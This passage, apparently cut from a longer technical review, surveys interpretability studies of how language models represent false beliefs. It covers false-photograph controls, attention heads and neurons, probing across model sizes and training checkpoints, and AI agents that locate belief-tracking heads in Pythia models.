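Psychologists separate reasoning about beliefs from reasoning about outdated records by replacing the person in the story with a picture, a control that goes back to Zaitchik (1990). Suppose a customer photographs the café counter with a carton of oat milk on it, and the coworker then replaces the carton with almond milk. The photograph still shows oat milk, just as Noor still believes there is oat milk. In both cases, the reader has to distinguish the earlier state from the present one and answer from the earlier one, but only Noor has a mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) uses a printed bus schedule in the same way. The transit agency has moved Route 9 back by an hour, and the model must say when the bus leaves according to the old schedule.

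A component that the model needs for both kinds of story isn't specific to beliefs, but one that it needs only for Noor's story might be.

The two stories don't match perfectly. The photograph correctly shows the moment the customer took it, whereas Noor is wrong about the present. Readers are told outright that somebody took a photograph, but they often have to infer what Noor believes from what she saw. They may also have to predict what Noor will do next, which has no equivalent for the photograph. The control therefore tests keeping two states apart, but not inferring beliefs from what someone saw or predicting actions from beliefs.

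### Heads that track photographs too

In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) applied this control to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model might solve false-belief stories with circuitry specialised for reasoning about minds, by recalling famous stories and their answers, or with more general computations.

In most false-belief tests, several things change at once. When Noor misses the swap, her belief stops matching the facts and the correct answer changes from "almond" to "oat". Sahin used matched sets of prompts that systematically vary the belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. This helps to distinguish a head that responds to the mismatch from one that responds to the word the model is about to produce. Of the two methods, causal mediation analysis tests which heads affect the answer, and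 representational similarity analysis compares activations across texts. If a head tracks the mismatch, its activations should be similar for all stories with a mismatch, whatever the objects and answers.

Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that track whether an earlier representation differs from the current state of the world. The model's answers depend on these heads whether the representation is a person's belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief stories by reusing a general mechanism for detecting outdated representations.

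This is the most direct evidence against machinery used only for beliefs, although it comes from one model. It is weaker evidence against memorisation, because photograph stories have the same plot as false-belief stories and also appear in the psychological literature. A model could have learned one pattern that covers both. The same heads can also matter in both conditions without mattering equally. Finally, the model must register that Noor missed the swap before it can signal that her belief is out of date. Photograph stories don't require that step, so they can't show whether it is specific to minds.

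### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

Linguists have long disagreed about whether beliefs need their own analysis. Formal semantics, which describes meaning with logic, treats beliefs separately from paintings, memories and hypotheticals because they each allow different inferences. If Lois believes that Superman can fly, it doesn't follow that she believes Clark Kent can, even though they are the same person. Gilles Fauconnier instead treated all these contexts as "mental spaces", which a speaker opens with phrases like "Alice believes" or "in the painting". The same object can have different properties in different spaces.

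Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, asked which of these descriptions fits language models. Their texts give an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a dream, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace to control which colour a model names in one type of context, then used the same subspace on the other types. If $F$ is the share of cases in which the swap makes the model name the alternative colour, the measure of sharing is

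$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{F_{\text{other types}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{same type}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

where $F_{\text{random}}$ comes from a random subspace of the same size. The researchers decided in advance to count an index of 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism.

| Model | Same type | Other types | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
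| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

All three averages passed the threshold, although the lowest of three repetitions was 0.67 for Qwen and 0.66 for Falcon3. A subspace trained on statements about the past also worked for statements about the future. Beliefs did not stand out. Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals was slightly better than between other contexts of different kinds, and paintings were a partial exception.

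The shared subspace may carry less information than the term "router" suggests. Each text offers one real colour and one alternative, so the subspace only has to signal "not the real one". The task is harder when the text contains two alternatives, such as what Alice used to believe and what she believes now. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the router for her past belief had no effect on questions about her present belief, and vice versa. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for, say, a belief and a painting would also be separate if compared directly.

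Some of the transfer could also come from copying the colour itself. In Qwen2.5-3B, even a random one-dimensional swap produced the alternative colour in 58% of cases. But when the researchers copied activations from a text about a painting with a different colour, the model usually named the alternative colour from its own text. Running this check on every pair of contexts would show how much of the transfer between types does not depend on copying the colour.

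The main experiment also states the beliefs outright, as in "Alice believes the cup is green". Its models have only about 3 billion weights, and in Steele and colleagues' other study, models of that size couldn't reliably infer beliefs. The transfer results therefore concern looking up a stated belief rather than inferring one.

A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-14B included colours that the model had to infer. A subspace trained on inferred beliefs controlled inferred colours in paintings almost completely (0.996, where 1 is full control). This subspace belongs to the value slot, which may represent colours in general. But on average, transfer between contexts was better when both colours were inferred or both were stated (0.88) than when one was inferred and the other stated (0.72). This model thus seems to represent inferred colours differently from stated ones, in a way that beliefs and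 paintings share.

### Looking for a theory-of-mind network

Brain research gives a reason to expect specialisation. Some brain regions respond more when people read stories about false beliefs than when they read stories about false photographs, particularly regions at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and in the medial prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists call a pair of conditions used to find such regions a functional localiser. To use one on a language model, researchers look for units (single numbers in its activations) that respond more to one condition than to the other.

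In 2023, Jamali and colleagues found units in language models that respond differently in true- and false-belief trials, and likened them to single neurons in the human brain. A unit that detected any outdated record, not just an outdated belief, would also respond differently, so the resemblance alone can't show that a unit is specific to reasoning about minds.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 11 language models on 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories. They set the 1% of units that ranked highest in this comparison to zero and tested the models on ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM. Scores fell no more than after removing random units or the least active ones. Removing units that responded more to hard than to easy arithmetic lowered theory-of-mind scores more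 than removing the supposed theory-of-mind units did.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with a more brain-like layout, in which neighbouring units on a two-dimensional sheet respond alike. They then ran localisers from human brain imaging on it. They report a network for theory of mind, but its units separated beliefs from photographs only slightly, with a $d'$ of 0.15, compared with 0.54 for arithmetic and 1.39 for language. If the responses follow normal curves of equal width, 0.15 means that a belief question produces a stronger response than a photograph question about 54% of the time. The language figure comes from a much easier comparison, between sentences and lists of made-up words, so the gap overstates how poorly the model separates beliefs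 from photographs.

### Theory of mind and implied meaning

Tsvilodub and colleagues used far more material to examine whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatics, the ability to understand what speakers mean beyond their literal words. In one of their stories, Luca and Giulia are stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding, and Luca says, "Great, we'll be early". To understand him, Giulia has to consider what he thinks and what he wants her to notice. In people, the two abilities appear to use overlapping brain regions.

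Across 48 open-weight models, accuracy on theory of mind had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on pragmatics. After accounting for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did. But a model can be good at both for many reasons, so the researchers also intervened on 20 of the models.

The researchers used GPT-5 to write 1,400 stories for four localisers. One compares stories about beliefs and desires with stories about photographs, mechanical events and physical descriptions. Another changes only the question about a story. For example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The model has to say either what Ben believes about the offer or how much money he ends up with. The researchers then set up to 1% of the model's units to zero, choosing those that best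 distinguished the two conditions. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the units that distinguished the conditions least.

| Tests | Fall after removing the localised units | Additional fall compared with control units |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatics | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

The numbers are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, with 95% intervals. Pragmatics scores fell along with theory of mind scores, as expected if the two share units. But removing the control units instead caused most of the same fall, so only a small part of it depends on which units the localiser selected. Scores on the two general language tests showed no clear decline, but the data also didn't establish that pragmatics scores fell more than these did.

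Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The localisers based on beliefs and games account for most of the effect. The one based on irony and deception should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, but it didn't produce the predicted pattern, a result the researchers call puzzling.

A more direct test of whether the units are specific to minds used a task with no people in it. Thirteen models read which object was in which of several boxes and had to say what one box contained. Removing the units identified with the belief localiser harmed performance on this task at least as much as on theory of mind. The units may therefore help a model track what is where, which a Sally-Anne story also requires. Wu and colleagues likewise found damage well beyond questions about minds when they altered the sensitive weights.

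### Separate neurons in larger models

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Instead of looking for active neurons, they looked for neurons that affect the answer. For each problem, they wrote a second version with a small change that reverses the correct answer, and estimated the importance of neuron $i$ as

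$$\big(a_i^{\text{changed}} - a_i^{\text{original}}\big)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $D$ is how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. The product approximates the effect of an interchange intervention on that neuron, and one calculation gives this approximation for every neuron.

The most important 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for pairs of tasks from the same domain, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's most important neurons with those from the changed version and measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks.

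| Domain of the altered neurons | Fall on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Altering social neurons affected social tasks about four times as much as other tasks. The effect on social tasks was smaller than the equivalent effect in each of the other three domains, so social tasks seem to share less machinery with one another than arithmetic or logic tasks do.

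Some of the separation could come from vocabulary, since social problems mention people and feelings while physical ones mention materials. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which knows these words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the neurons for language were separate from the rest, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from each other. In a further analysis, similarity between prompts didn't fully explain the overlap either. Vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

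Han and colleagues don't necessarily contradict Sahin, because they examined feed-forward neurons and Sahin examined attention heads. A model could use general-purpose heads to distinguish an earlier state from the present one and still use separate neurons for what it has learned about people. In Han and colleagues' example of a social problem, the model has to predict whether someone will feel angry or grateful, depending on whether another person took credit for their work or helped with a flat tyre. This requires knowledge about emotions but doesn't involve an outdated belief. Their example of a physical problem, whether a surface reflects sunlight, doesn't involve an outdated record either. To compare the two studies directly, researchers could apply Han and colleagues' method to matched stories about false beliefs and false photographs.

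### Attributing minds and reasoning about them

Theory of mind might also depend on how readily a model attributes minds to things in general. Developers train many models not to describe themselves as conscious, and this could conceivably weaken their reasoning about other minds. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and two Gemma-2 models. They altered the models' activations by either removing a direction linked to safety training or adding one linked to claims of consciousness. They then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how far various things have minds, intentions or feelings.

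| Average rating | Unaltered | Safety direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Humans | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

The ratings rose sharply for everything except humans, but theory-of-mind scores barely moved. Removing the safety direction changed accuracy by −1.4 percentage points on MoToMQA, a set of questions about nested mental states, and by +0.2 points on Hi-ToM. Neither change was statistically significant, and neither were the changes after adding the consciousness direction. An earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), found a fall of 4.2 points on Hi-ToM, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). The results are therefore evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out one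 of a few points.

Kim, Street and colleagues conclude that social reasoning is independent of the tendency to attribute minds. The exception for humans suggests a narrower conclusion, because tests such as Hi-ToM ask about human characters, and the models attributed about as much mind to humans as before. A better test would use false-belief stories about robots or animals, for which the ratings did change. If the models still predicted correctly where a robot will look for its charger, the evidence for independence would be stronger.

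The team also compared directions in the activations of Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. The average angle between the direction for attributing minds and the safety direction grew from 100° to 110°, while the angle between the safety and theory-of-mind directions stayed at 86°. But the theory-of-mind direction is the difference between correct and incorrect statements about characters' mental states, so it may represent correctness rather than anything social. The separation may also depend on how developers train a model. Kim, Street and colleagues report that, when they began the study, suppressing claims of consciousness made all the models they examined do worse on theory-of-mind tasks, and that this changed with each new release.

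### Does general machinery count as theory of mind?

If a model uses the same attention heads for Noor's belief as for an outdated photograph, one could argue that it has no theory of mind, only a way of dealing with outdated records. Muchovej and colleagues describe theory of mind as a causal model of mental states and behaviour. A mechanism that only detects outdated records doesn't meet that description, because it needn't represent desires or actions, such as Noor wanting to please a customer or reaching for a pitcher.

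But shared machinery alone doesn't show that a language model lacks a theory of mind. A calculator adds prices even though it uses the same circuits to add distances. Human theory of mind may also be built from general parts. On Fauconnier's account, people understand talk about beliefs with a general ability to set up mental spaces, and the puzzle about Lois and Superman follows from general rules for referring to something in one space from another. Some evidence from children fits this view, since three-year-olds fail the photograph version as well as the false-belief test.

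The brain regions that respond more to beliefs than to photographs suggest that people also have more specialised machinery. But this doesn't show that the whole ability resides in those regions, and people may well combine general and specialised parts. If so, a model with only the general parts could have only some of the human ability.

Whether a model treats beliefs as beliefs matters more than whether it uses this machinery only for reasoning about minds. Noor's belief depends on what she sees and changes if she reads the new carton. Together with her desire to serve the right drink, it leads her to serve the wrong one. The general mechanisms that Sahin and Steele and colleagues describe keep two states apart and select one of them. A theory of mind must also connect the selected state to perception, desire and action.

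An intervention that changes what a model says Noor believes might not change its prediction of what she will do. Steele and colleagues found a similar separation in their study of mental spaces, although their texts were about facts, not beliefs. Qwen2.5-3B read what colour an object was, along with a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Changing one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed its answer about who gets the object. A different subspace controlled that answer. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

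Researchers could test these connections by replacing Noor with a security camera that either records the swap or misses it. If the model computes what the camera recorded in the same way as what Noor knows, even the step from seeing to believing is general. Researchers could then look for components that the model needs to predict which drink Noor will say she is serving, but not to report what the camera's footage shows. Some of these components might only handle speech or action, so the test would also need a machine that acts on the footage, such as a label printer. The best candidates for machinery specific to minds would be components that the model needs to predict what Noor will say, but not what the printer will print.

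## Does internal structure track test performance across models and during training?

If a model's answers come from its representations of beliefs, the answers should be better where the representations are better. Researchers can look for this pattern across the stories one model reads, across different models, and across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). So far they have found it only in part. Probes recover a character's view more accurately from larger models and from instruction-tuned ones, but some of these models still answer badly. The closest match between a component and an ability comes from a study that AI agents ran on Pythia-1B, where the ability was reporting a belief that the text had just stated.

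### Comparing stories within one model

Comparing stories within one model removes the most obvious confounds, because the weights and training are the same for every story. Suppose a model answers 100 false-belief stories that the probe was not trained on, and for each story we record whether the probe is right and whether the model's answer is right. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
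|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Probe wrong | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model answers 38 of 80 stories correctly (48%) when the probe is right and 2 of 20 (10%) when the probe is wrong. If the probe's correctness and the model's were unrelated, both rates would be 40%.

In the 42 stories at the top right, the model seems to encode a belief but not use it. Its activations hold enough information for the right answer, yet it gives the wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar weakness, in which the connections between representation and planning are brittle and often need explicit activation. But a story can also be in this cell because the probe detects something that is only correlated with the belief, or because the model works out the belief and then picks the wrong letter, as Mistral did with Kofi and the storm.

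In the two stories at the bottom left, the model answered correctly without the representation that the probe detects. It may have guessed, taken a shortcut, or stored the belief in a form the probe can't detect, like the label "drink 1" in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Chance alone would account for 32 of the 38 stories at the top left, where both the model and the probe appear to succeed. The 18 stories at the bottom right may include a few whose official answer is wrong.

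For Mistral we know only the totals. The probe on its best attention head was right on 76% of false-belief texts, and the model answered 33% of false-belief questions correctly. If we treat these as the same items, the belief was encoded but not used in at least 43% of them (76 minus 33). Both could be right on anywhere from 9% to 33% of items, so the totals don't show whether the model answered correctly on the items where the probe succeeded.

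Even a full table like the invented one could mislead, because some stories are easier than others. Plain wording might help both the probe and the model, even if the model uses nothing that the probe reads. Mixing true-belief and false-belief stories would add to this problem, since Mistral's probe and its answers both did better on the true-belief ones. An intervention would test more directly whether the model relies on the direction that the probe reads. If it does, removing that direction should make many of the 38 correct answers at the top left wrong, but not change the two at the bottom left.

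### An attempt with integrated information

Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, tried to link theory-of-mind test scores to Φ, a single number computed from a whole sequence of activations. Φ comes from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Li reasoned that theory of mind depends on consciousness, so better test answers should go with higher Φ.

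The answers came from people. Li took the responses that adults gave in Strachan and colleagues' tests of hints, false beliefs, irony and strange stories, along with the score each response had received. Two versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B then read the questions and responses. For each token, Li reduced the activations to four numbers and recorded only whether each number was above or below its average. That leaves 16 possible states, and the measure is an average over them:

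$$\mu[\Phi] = \sum_{s=1}^{16} p(s)\,\Phi(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of tokens in state $s$. Li repeated this for many layers and for different parts of the text.

Φ would count as a sign of consciousness only if it separated good responses from bad ones across many questions and explained the difference better than ordinary summaries of the same activations. Li found no statistically significant evidence of this, though some patterns looked intriguing.

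This null result is very weak evidence about whether a model's score depends on its internal structure. The scores measure the performance of the people who wrote the responses, and a model can read a bad response without misunderstanding the question. Reducing a vector of several thousand numbers to four above-or-below values also discards nearly all of its information. Wrong answers to the false-belief questions were probably scarce too, because the people in Strachan and colleagues' study scored at ceiling on those questions.

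Li's use of Φ is also doubtful. The theory measures how a system's parts cause its next state, but here the next state depends heavily on the next word, which a person had already written. Li accepts that the network of four values is hypothetical and that even a positive result would not have shown that the activations were conscious.

### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Among the twelve models Bortoletto and colleagues tested, probes recovered the protagonist's view more accurately in larger models. For small models, instruction tuning mattered even more than size. It raised probe accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B, making probes more accurate on the tuned Llama-2-7B than on the base Llama-2-13B. Tuning made only a marginal difference in Llama-2-70B.

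The models' answers didn't follow the same pattern. According to Bortoletto and colleagues, the tuned Llama-2-7B had a joint accuracy of 55% on BigToM's forward belief task, about what it could get by always choosing the same letter. Llama-2-13B reached about 80%, but its probes did worse than the 7B model's. Tuning the 70-billion-weight model left its probe accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its joint accuracy from 78% to 56%. The answer format may explain some of this, but ranking the Llama-2 models' answer accuracy from their probe scores would still lead to large mistakes.

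Bortoletto and colleagues also fitted curves to probe accuracy as a function of model size. For the base models of both families, accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, with a close fit ($R^2$ of 0.98 for Llama-2 and 0.96 for Pythia). For the tuned Llama-2 models, a straight line fits almost perfectly. But there are only three Llama-2 models of each kind, so many different curves would fit them closely.

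They used each model's best layer, which favours models with more layers. If no layer contained any relevant information and each probe were tested on 400 texts, the accuracies would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The best of six layers, the number in the smallest Pythia, would then average about 53%, and the best of 80, the number in Llama-2-70B, about 56%. The real advantage is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, and it couldn't produce an accuracy of 80%. Choosing the layer on one set of stories and scoring it on another would remove this advantage.

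In early layers, the probes for the protagonist did worse than guessing, which Bortoletto and colleagues traced to overfitting, often within the first ten training steps. When they stopped training the probes earlier for one Llama-2 model, accuracy rose to chance. They kept the same training length for every probe because tuning it separately would have taken a lot of compute. A difference between two models could therefore partly reflect how quickly their probes overfit.

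General ability is the hardest confound to remove. Larger models do better at almost everything, so two measures that have nothing to do with each other can both rise with size. If $P$ is probe accuracy, $S$ the test score and $G$ general ability, the correlation between $P$ and $S$ that remains after accounting for $G$ is

$$r_{PS \cdot G} = \frac{r_{PS} - r_{PG}\,r_{SG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PG}^2)(1 - r_{SG}^2)}}$$

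As a hypothetical example, if general ability had a correlation of 0.9 with probe accuracy and 0.8 with test scores, probe accuracy and test scores would have a correlation of 0.72 with each other even if nothing else linked them. Six models are far too few to detect any further link, because the correlation that remains after controlling for general ability would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

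Larger models can also score higher on false-belief tests because of how the prompt is worded. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages that Trott and colleagues gave to 41 models. Larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones. The verb "thinks" explains much of this difference. The wording "David thinks the wine is in the" raised accuracy when David had not seen the wine being moved and lowered it when he had. Instruction tuning reduced this effect somewhat, while further training for reasoning strengthened it.

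Like Trott and colleagues, Kouwenhoven and colleagues attribute the verb's effect to how writers use it. They also isolated a "think" vector in the activations and showed through steering that it drives the models' answers. A researcher who compared internal measures with false-belief scores alone might therefore find a real link that reflects only an association with one verb.

### The change between 3 and 7 billion weights

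Steele and colleagues avoid some of these problems with stories about Carol, who sees only one of two painters. To pass, a model has to name the colour she saw, whether that painter acted first or last. All three models with about 3 billion weights failed. Qwen2.5-3B favoured the last colour mentioned, Pythia-2.8B relied on that colour so heavily that its accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw went first, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three models with about 7 billion weights passed.

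The models compared differ in family as well as size. Only Qwen shows the change within a single family, and Pythia was trained on far less text than the newer models. The threshold also depends on the prompt. Steele and colleagues found that with four solved examples, a model with 3 billion weights reached 87% regardless of order. They conclude that the model could already attribute beliefs from what a character sees but did not do so unprompted.

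The same kind of help failed for the smaller model on texts that state both a belief and a conflicting fact. Four examples raised the base Qwen2.5-7B to 95% on questions about the belief, but the smaller model learned a strategy that depended on sentence order. Steele and colleagues think the smaller model cannot keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact. If so, the models differ in ability and not just in how researchers prompt them. Other examples might still have helped the smaller model.

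For second-order beliefs, the threshold also depends on the story. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% when the story was about what was inside something, but between 57% and 65% when it was about an object that someone had moved. In the moved-object version, its answers mostly followed the order of the two locations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed both versions.

The study can't show whether the value slot and the router appear at the same point as the ability, because the researchers intervened only on models with at least 7 billion weights. They chose that size because smaller models failed. In their companion study of mental spaces, they found subspaces in 3-billion-weight models that switch between a stated belief and a fact, so at least part of the structure exists in models that fail the harder tests.

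Instruction tuning allows a more controlled comparison because model size stays the same. The value slot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matches the one in its base model as closely as the method can measure. But accuracy on plain second-order questions rises from 9% to 94% with tuning. Steele and colleagues infer that tuning has more effect on when a model uses its representations than on what it represents.

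This does not necessarily conflict with the 29-point gain that Bortoletto and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B. The value slot holds a colour without marking whose view it is, while their probe tests for a judgement about whether a statement is true for Noor. Bortoletto and colleagues gave the models a story and a statement but no question. A tuned model may be more likely to judge the statement without being asked, which would make the judgement easier to read at the last token. If so, part of the gain in probe accuracy comes from a change in how the model processes a prompt.

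### What develops first during training

Comparing checkpoints of the same model keeps architecture and size constant. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed three OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights and four Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights through training. They gave each checkpoint the 192 passages and compared the probabilities of the two locations, as Trott and colleagues had done.

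All the Pythia models and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed at chance throughout training. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in the main stage of pretraining. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and OLMo 2 models on between 3.9 and 5 trillion, so neither a large model nor a large amount of text was enough alone. Pythia's poor test performance is consistent with the probing results, in which Bortoletto and colleagues could read the protagonist's view from Pythia-12B only about 60% of the time.

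The next table shows average accuracy over the pretraining checkpoints. A model unaffected by what David saw would have the same preference in both conditions, so its two scores would add up to 100%. The last column shows how far their sum exceeds 100%.

| Model and final sentence | False belief | True belief | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B, "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% | 17.8 |
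| OLMo 2 13B, "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% | 7.6 |
| Pythia-12B, "David thinks the wine is in the" | 39.9% | 60.2% | 0.1 |
| Pythia-12B, "David goes to get the wine from the" | 28.8% | 68.1% | −3.1 |

The verb "thinks" changes OLMo 2's false-belief score by 38 points, far more than the model's sensitivity to what David saw. These averages include many early checkpoints, so they understate the results of the finished model, which scored slightly above chance on false-belief passages without "thinks". But when its scores on those passages suddenly rose late in pretraining, its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" suddenly fell. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that the verb's effect arises during OLMo 2's pretraining. Later instruction tuning helped the 13-billion-weight model most on false beliefs without "thinks".

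Rivière and colleagues then asked whether a model learns to track events before it learns to track what people know about them. They added questions about where the object started, where it ended up, who first put it there and who moved it. In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on three of these four generally rose earlier than accuracy on false beliefs, and finished higher. We would expect this order if tracking beliefs requires tracking the situation. It could also arise because the passage states the answers to the factual questions, which makes them easier.

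The exception fits poorly with the first explanation. When asked who had put the wine in its original place, the model consistently favoured Marta, who moved it later, over David. It made the same mistake when the researchers matched the wording of the two questions. Working out David's belief should depend on knowing that he put the wine in the garage, but the model was better at answering questions about his belief than about who put the wine there.

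OLMo 2 13B also failed on Marta's own belief. She moved the wine to the fridge and always knows where it is, yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage. The error was larger when David had missed the move, although that makes no difference to what Marta knows. The model may have represented that someone in the story had a false belief without linking that belief to the right person. A probe that tells false-belief stories from true-belief ones could succeed on such a model and track the model's test score during training, even though the representation it found did not specify whose belief was false.

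Rivière and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results show when an ability appears during training but not what changed inside the model. They could only use models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, which excludes the leading models.

### Heads found by AI agents

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of measurement. People set the goal, and a system of AI agents proposes hypotheses about how models work, runs experiments and checks the results. In the study of belief, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and examined several small open-weight models, mainly Pythia-1B.

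The prompts state a false belief outright, such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles." The model then completes either "James thinks the final is held in" (Los Angeles) or "In reality, the final is held in" (New Jersey). The agents used 227 pairs of facts and false alternatives and counted an item as correct if the model assigned the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. They ranked attention heads with the same kind of sensitivity measure that Wu and colleagues applied to single weights, then set the output of the top heads to zero.

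| Pythia-1B | What James believes | What is true | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 86% | 78% | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 zeroed | 34% | 71% | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 zeroed | 100% | 21% | 8.23 |

Removing the head in layer 4 makes the model usually give the true location, even when asked about James. Removing the other three makes it nearly always repeat his belief, even when asked about reality. Zeroing randomly chosen heads made little difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate heads for beliefs it attributes to others and for its own factual knowledge.

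Here too, a model's accuracies on the two questions would add up to 100% if it ignored which one it was asked. The intact model's accuracies add up to 164%, but removing the head in layer 4 lowers the sum to 105%. Removing the head therefore almost stops the model from responding to the difference between the two questions, as well as creating a preference for one answer.

That makes the head important for this task, but the task needs very little theory of mind, because the model only has to copy James's answer from the sentence before the question. Pythia-1B stayed at chance on Rivière and colleagues' stories throughout pretraining, so having this head isn't enough to work out a belief from what somebody saw. In the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the corresponding head is in the first layer, where a head can use little more than the words and their positions. The head may just link the two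 mentions of James and carry forward what came after the first.

The small rise in perplexity doesn't rule this out, because damage to a rarely needed kind of copying would hardly change the average over ordinary text. The agents could test it by replacing James with a misprinted poster that gives Los Angeles as the location. If zeroing the head also made the model misreport the location on the poster, the head would not be specific to beliefs.

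The agents found a single head of this kind in seven of eight open-weight models. The exception, Pythia-410M, was also the only model at chance on attributed beliefs. However, the agents searched only models that scored above chance, so part of the apparent link between structure and performance comes from the method.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 49% and 69% for attributed beliefs on a multiple-choice version of the test. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 84% on the version that compares probabilities. These scores cannot be used to rank the models because the formats differ.

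### Do the heads and the abilities grow together?

To follow the heads during pretraining, the agents repeated the test on Pythia-1B checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 143,000. The model reported stated beliefs well by step 2,000, about 1% of the way through training, but only gradually learned to give the fact when James believed otherwise. The effect of removing each group of heads grew over the same period. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the heads form alongside the abilities they support.

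At checkpoint $t$, the effect of removing a group of heads is

$$E_t = A_t - B_t$$

where $A_t$ is the intact model's accuracy and $B_t$ its accuracy without those heads. If $B_t$ stays low throughout, $E_t$ must rise whenever $A_t$ does. For the heads that protect facts, this is still informative. It shows that the model couldn't make its later gains without them, so the gains did not come from some other part of the network that works independently. But the curves for $E_t$ and $A_t$ are not two separate pieces of evidence that happen to agree.

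The head for attributed beliefs tracks test performance less closely. The model was already good at the task by step 2,000, but removing the head hurt performance more later in training. This suggests that the model first reported beliefs in a way that depended less on this head. A search for important heads at step 2,000 might have found different ones.

The two training studies also found that models learned beliefs and facts in opposite orders. OLMo 2 became accurate on most facts of the story before it became accurate on false beliefs, whereas Pythia-1B learned to report James's belief before it learned to answer correctly about the world. The tasks explain the difference, because in both studies the model first learned to give the answer that was in the text. Rivière and colleagues' passages state the facts, and the model must infer the belief, while the prompts about James state the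 belief, and the model must recall the fact from training.

The agents then strengthened the heads instead of removing them. A probe classified each question as about a belief or a fact, and the system amplified the matching heads. On new facts, accuracy rose by 15.3 points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. A hint in the prompt added at most 3.1 points. Amplifying the heads can therefore help correct answers, but the largest gain came in Pythia-410M, the one Pythia model where the agents had found no clear head for attributed beliefs. Part of the benefit may come from the probe's classification of the question.

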